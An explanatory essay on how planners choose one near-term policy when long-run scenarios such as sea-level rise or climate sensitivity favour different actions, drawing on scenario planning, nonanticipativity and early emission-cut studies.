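# Choosing a near-term policy when long-run scenarios recommend different actions

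## One decision now, several possible long runs

Long-term policy analysis deals with decisions whose results depend on conditions decades away. A sea wall or power station built this decade will probably still be standing when the climate, the population and the price of energy have changed, and nobody can forecast those changes with much confidence. Planners commonly respond by writing several scenarios, each an internally consistent account of how the long run could go. For each scenario, they assume it is true and work out the best action.

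Planning for each scenario separately can produce plans that call for different actions over the next ten years. A government can carry out only one set of actions in that time, and it has to choose them before it knows which scenario will occur. Most research on this problem comes from climate, energy and water planning, but a simple example with one city and six numbers is enough to show how it arises.

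### The flood works

Suppose a coastal city must decide what flood defenses to build over the next ten years. The sea may rise slowly or quickly over the century. The city's engineers have estimated the cost, in billions, of three sizes of defenses under each scenario (the numbers are fictional).

| Works in the first ten years | Total cost if the sea rises slowly | Total cost if the sea rises fast |
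|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 110 |
| Medium | 25 | 55 |
| Large | 50 | 40 |

Each figure covers the whole century and includes building, upkeep, flood damage and whatever the city does later, assuming it makes the best response still open to it. Small works cost 110 if the sea rises fast, because the city pays for the flooding and then for a second, hurried round of building. Large works cost less if the sea rises fast than if it rises slowly. One explanation is that they take up waterfront land, which the engineers count as a loss if the sea rises slowly because the city could have kept using it, whereas a fast rise would have flooded that land anyway.

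If the city knew that the sea would rise slowly, it would build small works, at a cost of 10. If it knew that the sea would rise fast, it would build large works, at a cost of 40. Each choice is the first step of a scenario-specific plan, meaning the plan for the whole century that would be best if one scenario were known to be true from the start. The plan for a slow rise might be small works now and slightly higher walls in the 2060s, and the plan for a fast rise might be large works now and pumping stations behind them later. Because the two plans differ at the first step, the city can't start building tomorrow and put off the argument over which to follow, as it could if they differed only in the 2060s.

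The resolution date is when the city can tell the scenarios apart. In the example, tide gauges and measurements of the polar ice sheets make this possible at the end of the ten years. The near-term policy, or first step, is what the city does before that date. Recourse is what it does afterwards to correct the first step, using what it has learned. If the city chooses small works and the sea rises fast, the higher walls it then builds in a hurry are recourse, and the 110 already includes them.

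In practice, the date when uncertainty resolves is much less clear. *Modeling Uncertainty in a Large Scale Integrated Energy-Climate Model* (Labriet, Loulou and Kanudia, 2009) studies the world's energy system up to 2100 when the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, is unknown. It assumes that scientists will learn the exact value in 2040 and nothing significant before then. It also tests other dates and cites an argument that nobody can fully resolve this uncertainty in finite time. A real city would probably learn only part of the answer. After ten years, it might be able to rule out the slowest sea-level rise but still have little idea how fast the sea will be rising in 2090.

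A planner who looks for the cheapest plan in each scenario separately gets only two of the table's six figures, the 10 and the 40, which are the costs to a city that guessed right. The choice depends just as much on the costs to a city that guessed wrong, and those take extra work to calculate. Labriet and colleagues describe a method in which the planner takes the plan for one scenario, fixes its decisions up to the resolution date, and then finds the best continuation in every scenario. Fixing small works and continuing into a fast-rising sea gives the 110. (They did not do this in the 2009 study themselves, but they point to earlier work by two of them.) Even this procedure would miss the middle row, because medium works are never the cheapest choice when the rate of sea-level rise is known, so no scenario-specific plan begins with them. They enter the comparison only if the planner thinks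 to cost them separately.

### Why the city cannot just use the odds

Many decisions about an unknown future are easier than this one. If the city had a long, reliable tide record, and everyone agreed that a surge of a certain height had a one per cent chance of occurring in any year, the city would face ordinary risk. It could multiply each cost by its probability, add up the results for each option, and compare the totals. People might still disagree about how cautious to be, but they would be using the same numbers.

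*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, RAND, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Ignorance or disagreement about any one of these is enough. In the city, glaciologists may disagree about the model of how an ice sheet breaks up. They may agree on the model, but some may put the chance of a fast sea-level rise at one in twenty and others at one in two. Residents may accept all the science but disagree about how many billions an old harbour quarter is worth.

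Lempert and colleagues trace the idea to Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk from uncertainty and used "uncertainty" for unknowns that quantified probabilities describe poorly, and to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work on ambiguity. They credit the phrase itself to a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which they date to 2001, but it already appears in Lempert and Schlesinger's 2000 essay, *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change*.

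The flood table leaves out much of this. Its single figure in each cell implies that the engineers have agreed on a model and on a price for the harbour quarter, and that only the likelihood of a fast rise is in dispute. A real table would have a range in each cell, or there would be several tables, one for each party's valuation. The simple table is adequate here because doubt about the likelihood alone stops the city from choosing by average cost.

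Lempert and Schlesinger object to basing an optimal policy on subjective probabilities, which express a person's degree of belief, even when they come from experts. They call expert judgement an excellent source of information and accept that subjective probabilities are sometimes the best available means of deciding between policies. But a single set of probabilities assumes a single decision maker, whereas a society contains many people with different expectations, and some of them will pick the probabilities that suit their interests. In the city, families on the low ground have a reason to find the fast scenario likely, and taxpayers on the hill have a reason to doubt it. Evidence can narrow these differences. Lempert and Schlesinger think scientists might reach a consensus on climate sensitivity strong enough to convince any reasonable party, but they see no such prospect for questions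 like whether new technology will make emission cuts much cheaper.

### How planners met the problem

The word "scenario" came into planning from the film business. According to Lempert and colleagues, Herman Kahn wrote imaginary reports from the future while he was at RAND, and he reportedly took up the term when the nearby Hollywood studios dropped it for "screenplay". Scenario planning later became a standard exercise in companies and governments. A group names the decision it faces, lists the outside forces that could matter, ranks them by importance and uncertainty, and builds three or four stories from the top few. Participants may find a story unlikely or unpleasant, but nobody should be able to prove it impossible.

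Scenario planning can help organizations prepare for shocks. Shell is a favourite example because its managers had thought through a collapse in the oil price before one came in the early 1980s, and the company then reacted faster. But the purpose was to stretch people's expectations, and practitioners generally refused to attach probabilities to their scenarios. They refused because, as Lempert and Schlesinger explain, people give high odds to the futures they find comfortable and then stop preparing for the others. The refusal is sensible for that purpose, but it means that a group can finish with four vivid scenarios, a different sensible action for each, and no procedure for choosing.

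Lempert and colleagues make this one of their two main complaints about scenario planning (the other is that any three or four stories are an arbitrary selection). They were introducing a rival method, so their criticism deserves some skepticism, and they do mention planners who had started looking for policies that would hold up across a set of stories. Still, the gap was real, and sometimes deliberate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published 40 emissions scenarios in four families, which its experts produced with six models. The experts meant the set to show how uncertain future emissions were and left the recommendations to others.

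Optimising computer models made the difficulty sharper because they give a detailed plan for each scenario, starting in the first year. Labriet and colleagues worked out four such plans, which they call "perfect forecast" strategies, for holding warming to 2.5°C. Each assumed a different climate sensitivity, known from the outset. At the lowest sensitivity the best plan involved no climate policy, while at the highest it included capturing and storing carbon dioxide as early as the model's 2003–2008 period. They write that traditional scenario analysis produces several strategies even for the years before the uncertainty is resolved, which leaves the decision maker "in a quandary".

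They also point out that such a plan is realistic only until the resolution date. Before then, following the plan for a high sensitivity is feasible and means acting on a guess. After that date, the plan has the planner carry on as if the guess were right even though the true value is known, which no sensible government would do. So only the early part of a scenario-specific plan is a real option, and the later part has to be replaced by recourse.

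By then the IPCC had already replaced the question of the best course for the next 100 years with another, "what is the best course for the near-term given the long-term objective?" The new question appears in *Progress since the Second Assessment Report on Decision Analytical Frameworks*, part of the decision-making chapter in the IPCC's Third Assessment Report (2001). Part of the reasoning is that the United Nations climate convention requires governments to review their commitments periodically as the science develops, so nobody needs to set a century of policy all at once.

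The rest of the reasoning is about inertia, meaning how slow and expensive it is for a system to change course. Without inertia, the IPCC notes, governments could correct any emissions path later at no cost. The panel quotes a 1997 warning by Michael Grubb. If governments delay because they believe they are aiming for 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, they may find after a couple of decades that 400 is out of reach, however urgent it has become, and that even 450 would require a very disruptive change of direction. Inertia matters in the flood table too. If the city could build large works overnight at the ordinary price, small works would never lead to a bill of 110, and it could safely start small and wait for tide gauge readings.

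The wording of the new question shifted within the same assessment. In the synthesis volume, the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* (2001), the question is which near-term course is best given expected climate change and its "accompanying uncertainties". The first version makes the long-term objective sound already settled, which is strange, because in the worked example beside it governments act until 2020 without knowing whether their ceiling will be 450, 550 or 650 parts per million. The second version fits the city's position better. The IPCC also describes the choice as a balance between the risk of doing too little and the risk of doing too much, and it expects attitudes to that balance to differ between countries and between generations. Six years later, the IPCC (2007) repeated that climate policy is not a once-and-for-all decision and added that the decisions do not come at discrete intervals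 either, because they follow the pace of science and politics, which is a fair reason not to take a single resolution date too literally.

Under the new question, the city chooses only among small, medium and large works for the next ten years, but it still has to project sea level to the end of the century to fill in any cell of the table.

Researchers at RAND came to much the same question through the poor record of long-range prediction. In the 1950s RAND staff had developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers, and revise their own. One early panel, reporting in 1964, made eight specific projections for the year 2000, and by Lempert and colleagues' count seven of them failed. Climate policy raised the same doubt about forecasts. In RAND's *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits* (1996), Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes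 found that large uncertainties could make the usual kind of emissions plan, the one predicted to be best, unreliable, and they compared it with a simple policy that adapts as evidence comes in. Four years later Lempert and Schlesinger proposed that analysts stop asking what is likely to happen and ask what to do given that nobody can predict it. They argued that society doesn't yet know whether it will have to make very large cuts in emissions over the century, so it has to prepare for both possibilities.

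The 2003 book extended this to long-term policy in general. Lempert and colleagues call a decision long-term when events 30 or more years away significantly affect which near-term options people consider and which they choose. The flood works meet that test, although the city's decision covers only ten years.

The energy modellers and the RAND group both wanted one near-term policy, chosen with all the scenarios in view, but they differed on whether to assign them probabilities. Labriet and colleagues gave their four climate sensitivities probabilities of 25, 45, 15 and 15 per cent and looked mainly for the policy with the best average result, though they also discussed rules that put more weight on bad outcomes. Lempert and colleagues doubted that anyone could defend such figures for the far future, and looked instead for policies that do reasonably well across a wide range of scenarios.

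## Why a single near-term policy is needed

The energy modellers and the RAND group could agree on the need for one near-term policy because the case for it doesn't use probabilities. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What people do at a given time can depend only on what they know at that time.
2. Until the resolution date, nobody can tell which scenario is true.
3. So what people do before that date has to be the same in every scenario.

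Combining the flood city's two scenario-specific plans gives the instruction "build small works if the sea is going to rise slowly and large works if it is going to rise fast." No contractor could start work on this instruction, because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The city could instead act on a guess, a vote or a coin toss. None of these is affected by what the sea will do later, so the city would build the same works in both scenarios.

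The first premise is hard to doubt. The second is a claim about evidence and can be false. For example, if tide gauges could already distinguish slow sea-level rise from fast, the city could follow the right plan.

### Scenario bundles

*Scenarios and Policy Aggregation in Optimization under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar and Wets, working paper 1987, journal version 1991) gives the standard formal version of the argument. It starts from the premise that a plan made for one scenario relies on hindsight, which real decision-makers don't have.

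In their notation, a policy X lists a decision Xₜ(s) for every time t and every scenario s. At each time, the planner bundles together scenarios that nobody can tell apart with the information available at that time. The policy is implementable if, at every time t, Xₜ(s) = Xₜ(s′) for any two scenarios s and s′ in the same bundle.

Suppose the city divides its fast scenario into "fast" and "very fast". After ten years the gauges will show whether the rise is slow, but nobody will be able to tell fast from very fast until 2060. The following policy is implementable:

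| Scenario | First ten years | From then until 2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Medium works | Upkeep only | Upkeep only |
| Fast | Medium works | Higher walls | Pumping stations |
| Very fast | Medium works | Higher walls | Harbour quarter moves inland |

All three scenarios are in one bundle for the first ten years, so every entry in the first column is the same. In the second column, only the entries for the fast and very fast scenarios still have to match, and in the third, each scenario is in its own bundle. The requirement covers recourse as well as the first step. If the city planned higher walls for the fast case and pumping stations for the very fast case before 2060, the policy would no longer be implementable, even though its first step would be unchanged.

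Later authors usually call the same requirement nonanticipativity. Rockafellar (2017), in *Solving Stochastic Programming Problems with Risk Measures by Progressive Hedging*, says that a decision may depend only on what people have already observed. A recent survey, *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), requires equal decisions whenever two scenarios share the same history. *A Block-Activated Decomposition Algorithm for Multi-Stage Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (2025) calls such scenarios "information-equivalent".

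Modellers sometimes drop the non-anticipativity requirement temporarily, because a problem is easier to solve when its scenarios can be handled separately. *Benders Decomposition with Partial Non-Anticipativity Relaxation for Multi-Stage Stochastic Clean Energy Transition* (2026) keeps the requirement for investment decisions but relaxes it for the other decisions during the main calculation. Because nobody could carry out the relaxed solution as a plan, a correction step then holds the investments fixed and recalculates the other decisions with the requirement back in force. This can raise the cost, but under a mild assumption the increase is bounded.

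### When no first step is acceptable everywhere

A policy also has to stay within limits, such as a budget or a maximum water level. Rockafellar and Wets call a policy admissible if it meets each scenario's constraints in that scenario. The policy that combines the flood city's separate plans is admissible, since each plan was designed for its own scenario, but it is not implementable. A planner wants a policy that is both admissible and implementable.

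Rockafellar and Wets call implementability "logically inescapable", but they let the modeller waive admissibility in some situations. For example, a policy might break a constraint only in a few extreme or unlikely scenarios, or slightly exceed a minor limit in more ordinary ones. This distinction seems right. A city can overspend its budget and suffer for it, but it cannot build small works only in the scenarios where the sea rises slowly, because it must build before it knows how fast the sea will rise.

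The difference matters when no single first step is acceptable in every scenario. Suppose the council decides that the total cost must not exceed 45 billion, however fast the sea rises. If it rises slowly, small works (10 billion) and medium works (25 billion) meet the limit, but large works (50 billion) do not. If it rises fast, only large works (40 billion) meet the limit, because small works cost 110 billion and medium works 55 billion. In Rockafellar's formulation of a single-decision problem, the choice must lie in the overlap of all the scenarios' sets of permitted choices, which is empty here.

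If no option stays under the ceiling in both scenarios, the city can still follow only one plan over the next ten years, so either the ceiling or the list of options has to change. The council could raise the ceiling to 50, which would allow large works in both scenarios, or apply the ceiling to only one scenario. It could also ask the engineers for a design nobody has costed yet, perhaps one that buys the land for large works and leaves it empty.

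Climate modellers face the same problem with temperature targets. In *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026) represent uncertainty about the climate by 600 equally probable states of the world and look for one emissions policy to use in all of them. They require the policy to meet its target in a chosen share of the states, because if it had to succeed in all 600, the worst state would more or less determine the policy. Holding warming below 1.5°C in 95 per cent of the states is infeasible under their technological assumptions. Holding it there in 50 per cent is feasible, but requires a 2030 carbon price 64 per cent higher than planning separately for each state would suggest.

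Separate planning can also hide states in which the target is out of reach. When Gasser and colleagues plan for one state at a time, such a state produces no plan and so does not affect the results, but it still counts in their joint calculation.

Refusing to relax any constraint also has a drawback. In the IPCC's example with three possible ceilings, governments had to meet whichever one they eventually agreed on, whatever the cost, so their actions before 2020 had to keep 450 parts per million achievable. The strictest scenario therefore limited the first step for everyone, even though the modellers gave it only a one-in-three chance.

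### Four objections

Building nothing until gauge readings show which scenario is correct, as someone on the council will suggest, is also a near-term policy. It may turn out to be a good one. Ten years without new works is the same first step in both scenarios and has a cost in each, so the engineers should give it a row in the table.

People tend to exempt the existing arrangement from this comparison. In a paper on education policy, *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), the economist Charles Manski notes that institutions commonly keep the status quo unless there is strong evidence for an innovation. American drug regulators, for example, require a trial to show that a new drug works better. A planner can err by adopting a worse innovation or by keeping a worse status quo, and Manski sees no intrinsic reason to fear one error more than the other.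 He adds in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that a society that defers to the status quo may never learn how well the innovations would have worked.

Manski assumes that planners at least know from experience how well the status quo performs. The flood city's planners know only how its old walls have coped with the old sea level, which is little evidence of how they will cope with a higher one.

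A society still has a single near-term policy when its many decision-makers place different bets. Suppose a country has twelve coastal towns, some building small sea defences and others building large ones. The towns will build the same defences whether the sea rises slowly or fast, so together these defences are the country's near-term policy, and that policy is implementable. Spreading the bets is one way to hedge, and it can be a very good one.

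Manski makes the case with an imaginary disease, x-pox, which everyone will catch and which is fatal without effective treatment. Only one of the two available treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, half are certain to survive. Manski thinks there are reasonable arguments for either choice. The case for splitting is stronger if the disease arrives in two waves, because the first wave shows which treatment to give everyone in the second.

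He also shows how to choose the split. Suppose the existing treatment yields a known welfare W, and an innovation could yield anything from L, which is worse, to U, which is better. A share f of the population gets the innovation. If the innovation turns out as well as it could, the loss from not giving it to everyone is (U − W)(1 − f). If it turns out as badly as it could, the loss from having used it at all is (W − L)f. These losses are regret, the shortfall from the best available choice. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal, which gives

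f = (U − W) / (U − L).

In Manski's illustration, pupils on the existing curriculum complete 2.7 grades of high school on average, and a new summer program could lead to anything between 0 and 4. The formula puts 32.5 per cent of pupils in the program. The worst possible regret is about 0.88 of a grade, compared with 1.3 if no pupils get the program and 2.7 if they all do. As results from the first group come in over four years, the range narrows and the share rises to 40, 50, 70 and 100 per cent. The school district can carry out the whole sequence because each year's share depends only on what it knows by then.

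Splitting doesn't require a central planner. Manski points to American federalism, which lets states try different laws, and Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, considers whether functioning democracies could put such splits into practice. But if the towns choose independently, nobody chooses the mix, and all twelve might copy the first one to build. Each town also still has to choose its own works, and the three-step argument applies to it as it did to the city.

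Diversification also has limits. It treats identical people differently, and Manski (2025) reports in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that people who accept it for investments object to it for human beings. He responds that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, as in random tax audits or jury selection, though he accepts that a society may also insist on equal treatment afterwards. Large fixed costs can rule out diversification too, according to Manski (2008) in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*. Sometimes the effects of different policies can't be separated. Governments could impose different carbon rules on different firms, but all the emissions go into one atmosphere. Similarly, if the flood city's districts share a waterfront, water that comes in over a low wall will spread behind the high one.

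A management team with four scenarios still has only one budget, so it needs a single near-term policy. It would need one even if it had written no scenarios, because it has to act. Scenario planners may object that scenarios are meant to widen people's thinking, not to recommend actions. That is often correct about their purpose, and when no decision is pending, the argument for a single policy doesn't apply. The people who write the scenarios don't have to choose the policy themselves. They can stop at the stories, as the IPCC's emissions experts did, but somebody else will then have to decide what to do next.

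Planners must take the same near-term action across scenarios because they don't have a reliable forecast of which one will occur. With a reliable forecast, they could use the plan made for that scenario. This answers the remaining objection, that a single policy must rest on a single forecast and so forces planners to predict the future after refusing to.

The suspicion is understandable, since a hedge can look like a prediction. A city that builds large works because it fears the expense of being wrong acts the same way as a city convinced of a fast rise. But hedging and predicting led to different policies in the study by Gasser and colleagues. They weighed the costs of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, first separately in each of the 600 states and then with one policy for all of them. The shared policy had a carbon price of 425 dollars a tonne in 2030, above the 99th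 percentile of the 600 separate prices, so hardly any of the 600 possible forecasts would have led to a price that high.

### How much the argument leaves open

That carbon price is close to the top of the range across the separate plans, which shows that a single policy need not be a compromise between them. In the model, damage grows faster than temperature, and a given loss hurts more when people are already poorer. States with high warming therefore count heavily in the choice of policy, and the higher price acts as a kind of insurance against them. The shared policy reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2041, about two decades before the median separate plan. With different costs, the best hedge could instead be near the low end of spending. The three-step argument doesn't determine whether the works should be small, medium or large.

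The argument for a single policy does not include a rule for choosing one. Manski compares three well-known rules. Each produces a single policy that a school district could carry out immediately, but the policies differ even in the simple school example. A planner who maximizes average welfare using personal probabilities gives the program to every pupil if its expected result is above 2.7 grades, and to none if it is below. A planner who considers only the worst outcome gives it to none, because the program might yield 0. A planner who follows the regret rule gives it to 32.5 per cent of pupils.

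The length of the near term can also vary. The flood example uses ten years, but if better ice-sheet measurements could distinguish between the scenarios in four, the city would need a common policy for only four years. In the table with three scenarios, two of them have to share a policy until 2060. Gasser and colleagues make the extreme assumption that nobody ever learns which of the 600 states is true, so their shared policy runs to the end of the model, in 2510. They defend this partly by arguing that scientists have made limited progress in narrowing the key uncertainties in past decades, and that the evidence needed to settle them may never appear if the world warms only a little. They acknowledge that learning would change the later part of the policy, and expect the policy to move gradually towards the separate plans as knowledge improves. But they think learning would have to be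 very fast to change the 2030 carbon price much.

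## Checking whether the scenarios disagree about the next decade

Needing a single near-term policy does not always mean facing a hard choice. Plans that end very differently can begin in the same way, and when they begin differently, a wrong start may be cheap to correct. A planner can find out in five steps:

1. List the actions that somebody must settle before the resolution date.
2. Work out the best plan for each scenario.
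3. Compare the plans, but only up to the resolution date.
4. Run each plan's first step through every other scenario, with the best later correction.
5. Record what each wrong guess costs.

### Running the comparison

The flood city's list includes the size of the works. It leaves out the pumping stations of the 2060s but may include the land for them, because somebody else could build there if the city doesn't reserve the site this decade. An action generally belongs on the list if ignoring it for ten years would decide it by default.

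Comparing only the early part of each plan can remove a disagreement. If the best plans for a fast and a very fast rise both begin with large works and differ only in what the city does after 2060, the council doesn't have to choose between them yet. But if the plans diverged before gauge readings could show which scenario was happening, the shared first step might not be the best one.

The fourth step takes the most work. *The role of Projects of Common Interest in reaching Europe's energy policy* (2025) tests five long-term plans for the European energy system against three possible departures from them: weaker targets, delayed pipelines and no pipelines. With three planning horizons, this takes 45 model runs on top of the 15 that produce the plans. In each of the 45, the model can still add generation, storage, conversion or carbon removal after the departure. Without these additions,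 the study would overstate the cost of a wrong guess.

The list of corrections needs some thought. In *Planning minimum regret CO2 pipeline networks* (2025), the operator lays the same pipes in the first period in every scenario and can upgrade them later, for example by raising the pressure so that they carry more. The calculation also credits later investments with the value they still have when the planning period ends, because otherwise a correction made near the end would look too expensive.

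For the flood city, the last step gives two numbers. Small works cost 70 billion more than large works if the sea rises fast, and large works cost 40 billion more than small works if it rises slowly. In general, let C(a, s) be the total cost of first step a in scenario s, including the best later correction. The scenarios disagree about two first steps, a and b, only if

C(a, s) − C(b, s)

is negative in one scenario and positive in another. For small and large works, it is −40 if the sea rises slowly and +70 if it rises fast. If large works were cheaper in both scenarios, the city could build them without knowing anything more about the sea, even if the total bill varied enormously.

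The disagreement can also be real but trivial. If the two differences were −1 and +2, the council could reasonably choose by how the works would look from the promenade. Optimising models are prone to this kind of disagreement. Labriet and colleagues mention the "razor edge" effect of linear programming, the technique behind their energy model. When one technology is slightly cheaper than another, the best plan may use it exclusively, and a small change in the scenario can switch the plan entirely to the other. The two plans look like opposites, and it only becomes clear in the fourth step that they cost about the same.

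### What makes a wrong start expensive

Early choices do less damage when the equipment wears out quickly. In the 2009 energy model, transport before 2040 looks much the same in all the plans, partly because vehicles don't last long enough for early choices to matter after the resolution date, and partly because the carbon price is still too low to change what people drive. Power stations and refineries last for decades. Buildings, roads and the layout of cities can affect emissions for more than 50 years, according to Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*. They thought planning decisions from the decade after the Second World War were still affecting emissions then.

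A system can also change more slowly than its parts wear out. Mines, ports, pipelines and power stations depend on one another, so replacing one may be pointless until the others change too. Ha-Duong and colleagues cite evidence that, without specific policies, new energy sources took about 50 years to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of their eventual potential. They argue that the climate-economy models of the time represented about 20 years of inertia and that the real figure was closer to 40 to 60 years.

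Some options will be available later only if someone prepares for them now. The World Resources Institute's *Climate Change Requires Long-Term Action* (2019) gives the examples of next-generation nuclear plants and large carbon capture and storage facilities. A country may not need either now, but it can't have them in 2040 without earlier technical development, preparatory studies and public agreement. This preparation is often much cheaper than the project, and it belongs on the list of near-term actions as a separate item.

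None of this establishes whether to act early. Ha-Duong and colleagues point out that inertia raises the cost of cutting emissions prematurely as well as the cost of speeding up after a delay. The scenarios disagree only when the same action is worthwhile in one and a mistake in another, so a long-lived investment doesn't necessarily create a disagreement. A new hospital on high ground might stand for 80 years, but if the city needs it whether the sea rises slowly or fast, the city should build it.

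### Long-run uncertainties that change the first step

An anticipatory effect occurs when uncertainty about the long run changes the best action now. Labriet and colleagues distinguish uncertain events that induce anticipatory actions from those that don't, and acknowledge that telling them apart often takes trial and error.

To test whether an uncertainty affects the decision, the planner finds the best single near-term policy twice, first with the full range of outcomes in the model and then with one middle value in place of the range, and compares the actions before the resolution date. If the actions are the same, the uncertainty has no anticipatory effect and the planner can leave it out of this decision. Labriet and colleagues found no anticipatory effect for economic growth after 2040, but they did find one for climate sensitivity.

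Growth directly affects energy demand and emissions, so it is surprising that uncertainty about it did not change the first step. The test is worth running because it can show that a large uncertainty doesn't affect the first step or that a less obvious one does. *Short-Term Decisions Under Long-Term Uncertainty* (Tol, 1997) examines uncertainty about future policymakers' motives. If today's government wants to limit total emissions over a long period, and its successors may be less ambitious, it should cut more now. In *Uncertain long run emissions targets, CO2 price and global energy transition* (2010), energy producers know that governments will set either a hard or a soft emissions cap in 2020, but they don't know which, and this uncertainty affects what they invest in beforehand.

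### Two findings about early emission cuts

In the 1990s, two groups of researchers studied whether uncertainty about climate change should alter what governments did first, and they reached conclusions that seem opposed. Their cost figures are long out of date, but the reasons they differed are still useful.

*A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) compared two policies for 1992–2002. Under the moderate policy, the world only conserves energy. Under the aggressive one, it also begins to switch away from fossil fuels. After 2002, governments follow the cheapest path that keeps warming within a "climate target", the amount of warming it is best to accept. With a climate sensitivity of 2.5°C, the aggressive start was cheaper if the target turned out to be below 2.1°C, and the moderate start was cheaper if it was above. With a sensitivity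 of 4.5°C, the dividing line was 2.9°C.

So the scenarios did disagree about the first step. A follow-up study gives a better idea of how much was at stake. Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt (1994), in *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices*, reran the comparison with revised assumptions about the other greenhouse gases. A workshop volume edited by Nakicenovic, Nordhaus and colleagues (1994), *Integrative Assessment of Mitigation, Impacts, and Adaptation to Climate Change*, contains the paper with its full calculations. These are the costs for a sensitivity of 2.5°C, in billions of 1990 dollars a year, spread evenly over 1992–2100 at a 5 per cent discount rate:

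| First step, 1992–2002 | Target turns out to be 3°C | Target turns out to be 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate cuts | 13 | 249 |
| Aggressive cuts | 22 | 227 |

The table has the same form as the one for the flood works. Starting aggressively when the target is loose wastes 9 billion a year, and starting moderately when it is strict wastes about 22 billion. Lempert and colleagues call the difference between the first steps comparatively small, mainly because the cost depends so much more on the target. That is true, but policymakers can't choose how dangerous warming will be, so the gap between the columns is a poor measure of how much the first step matters. Within each column, the unnecessary aggressive start adds about 70 per cent to a small cost, and the inadequate moderate start adds about 10 per cent to a very large one.

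They then tested for an anticipatory effect by adding sudden climate changes triggered when warming reaches 1.5°C. In one case, nature loses most of its capacity to absorb carbon dioxide. With a 3°C target, this raises the cost of the moderate start from 13 billion to 31 billion a year but narrows the gap between the two starts from 9 billion to 7 billion. The dividing line between them moves by only 0.2°C. Of the sudden changes they tried, only a jump in climate sensitivity moved the dividing line significantly.

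Lempert and colleagues acknowledge two limits that weaken this evidence against early action. The calculation assumes that by 2002 policymakers know enough about the sudden change to plan for it. It also leaves out extra damage, such as the loss of ecosystems, which could justify a stricter target and so favour the aggressive start.

The largest savings came from research and development, which was outside the original comparison. If it narrowed the cost gap between fossil and clean equipment by 2 per cent a year, the total cost fell by roughly half with either first step. Starting to narrow the gap in 2002 instead of 2012 saved about another 15 per cent when the target was strict. Both the 2 per cent rate and the low cost of the research itself were arbitrary assumptions. Still, Lempert and Hammitt (1993), in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, argued that research, institutional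 reform and technical aid to developing countries mattered more in the near term than emission targets. A planner who compared only moderate and aggressive first-step cuts would have missed all three options.

Ha-Duong and colleagues reached the conclusion that seems opposed. Their study is the source of the IPCC's worked example, in which governments learn only in 2020 whether the ceiling on carbon dioxide will be 450, 550 or 650 parts per million. In their model, the cost of cutting emissions in a given year is proportional, apart from some scaling factors, to

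x² + D²A²

where x is the share of emissions cut, A is the change in x since the year before, and D is the time in years that the energy system takes to change. The x² term is the lasting cost of running a cleaner system, and the D²A² term is the cost of getting there. Making the same cut in half the time doubles A, which makes the second term four times as large in each year and twice as large in total, before discounting. The calculations use values of 20 and 50 years for D.

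If governments know from the start that the ceiling is 550, the best policy cuts 2020 emissions by 3 to 7 per cent, beyond any measures that pay for themselves. If they know only that the three ceilings are equally likely, the best cut is 9 to 14 per cent. The average ceiling is 550 in both cases, so the difference is a clear anticipatory effect, and removing the uncertainty reduces the best cut by about half or more.

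The cost of delay explains this. At a 3 per cent discount rate and with D at 50 years, starting in 2020 instead of 1997 adds 70 per cent to the total cost of staying below 450 parts per million, but only 10 per cent to the cost of staying below 550. With D at 20 years, the figures are 25 and 3 per cent. Waiting therefore adds little to the cost unless the ceiling is strict, and the danger of switching late to a ceiling of 450 outweighs the waste of making early cuts that a ceiling of 650 would not require.

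Both groups found that early action is worthwhile if the limit turns out to be strict, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest. They disagree about how much a late start would then cost. The cost is about 10 per cent in the 1994 table and 25 to 72 per cent in the 1997 study, and several assumptions contribute to the difference.

One explanation is the length of the delay. Both earlier policies include the same energy conservation from 1992, but they differ in when the world begins to replace fossil-fuel equipment. Because clean plants take ten years to build, the first ones open in 2002 under the aggressive policy and in 2012 under the moderate one. Ha-Duong and colleagues model a 23-year wait before any cut that costs money. But Lempert and colleagues reported that the gap stayed small when they varied the first period between 5 and 20 years, so the length of the delay can't be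 the whole explanation.

The models also calculate the cost of a faster transition differently. In the earlier model, moving faster means building clean plants sooner and scrapping some fossil-fuel plants early. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of trained people or capital could make a rapid transition more expensive than they calculated. In the later model, the cost of changing rises with the square of the pace, and a high D represents all the interlinked systems that a plant-by-plant account leaves out.

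Finally, the earlier studies report the cost of meeting each target but not its probability, whereas the best early cut in the 1997 study depends on the probability assigned to the strict ceiling. A reader who thought that ceiling very unlikely could accept the 1997 study's account of inertia and still prefer to start slowly.

Their results also indicate how much of the extra early cut is due to inertia. At a 3 per cent discount rate, uncertainty raises the best cut in 2020 from 7 to 14 per cent when D is 50, and from 5 to 12 per cent when D is 20, an increase of seven percentage points in both cases. They also tried a second cost formula, which adds a cost for speed only when cuts proceed faster than equipment normally wears out. With this formula, uncertainty adds eleven points when inertia is high and five when it is low. Greater inertia always makes delay more expensive under a strict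 ceiling, but whether it makes uncertainty a stronger reason for early cuts depends on the cost formula.

### Actions that appear in many plans

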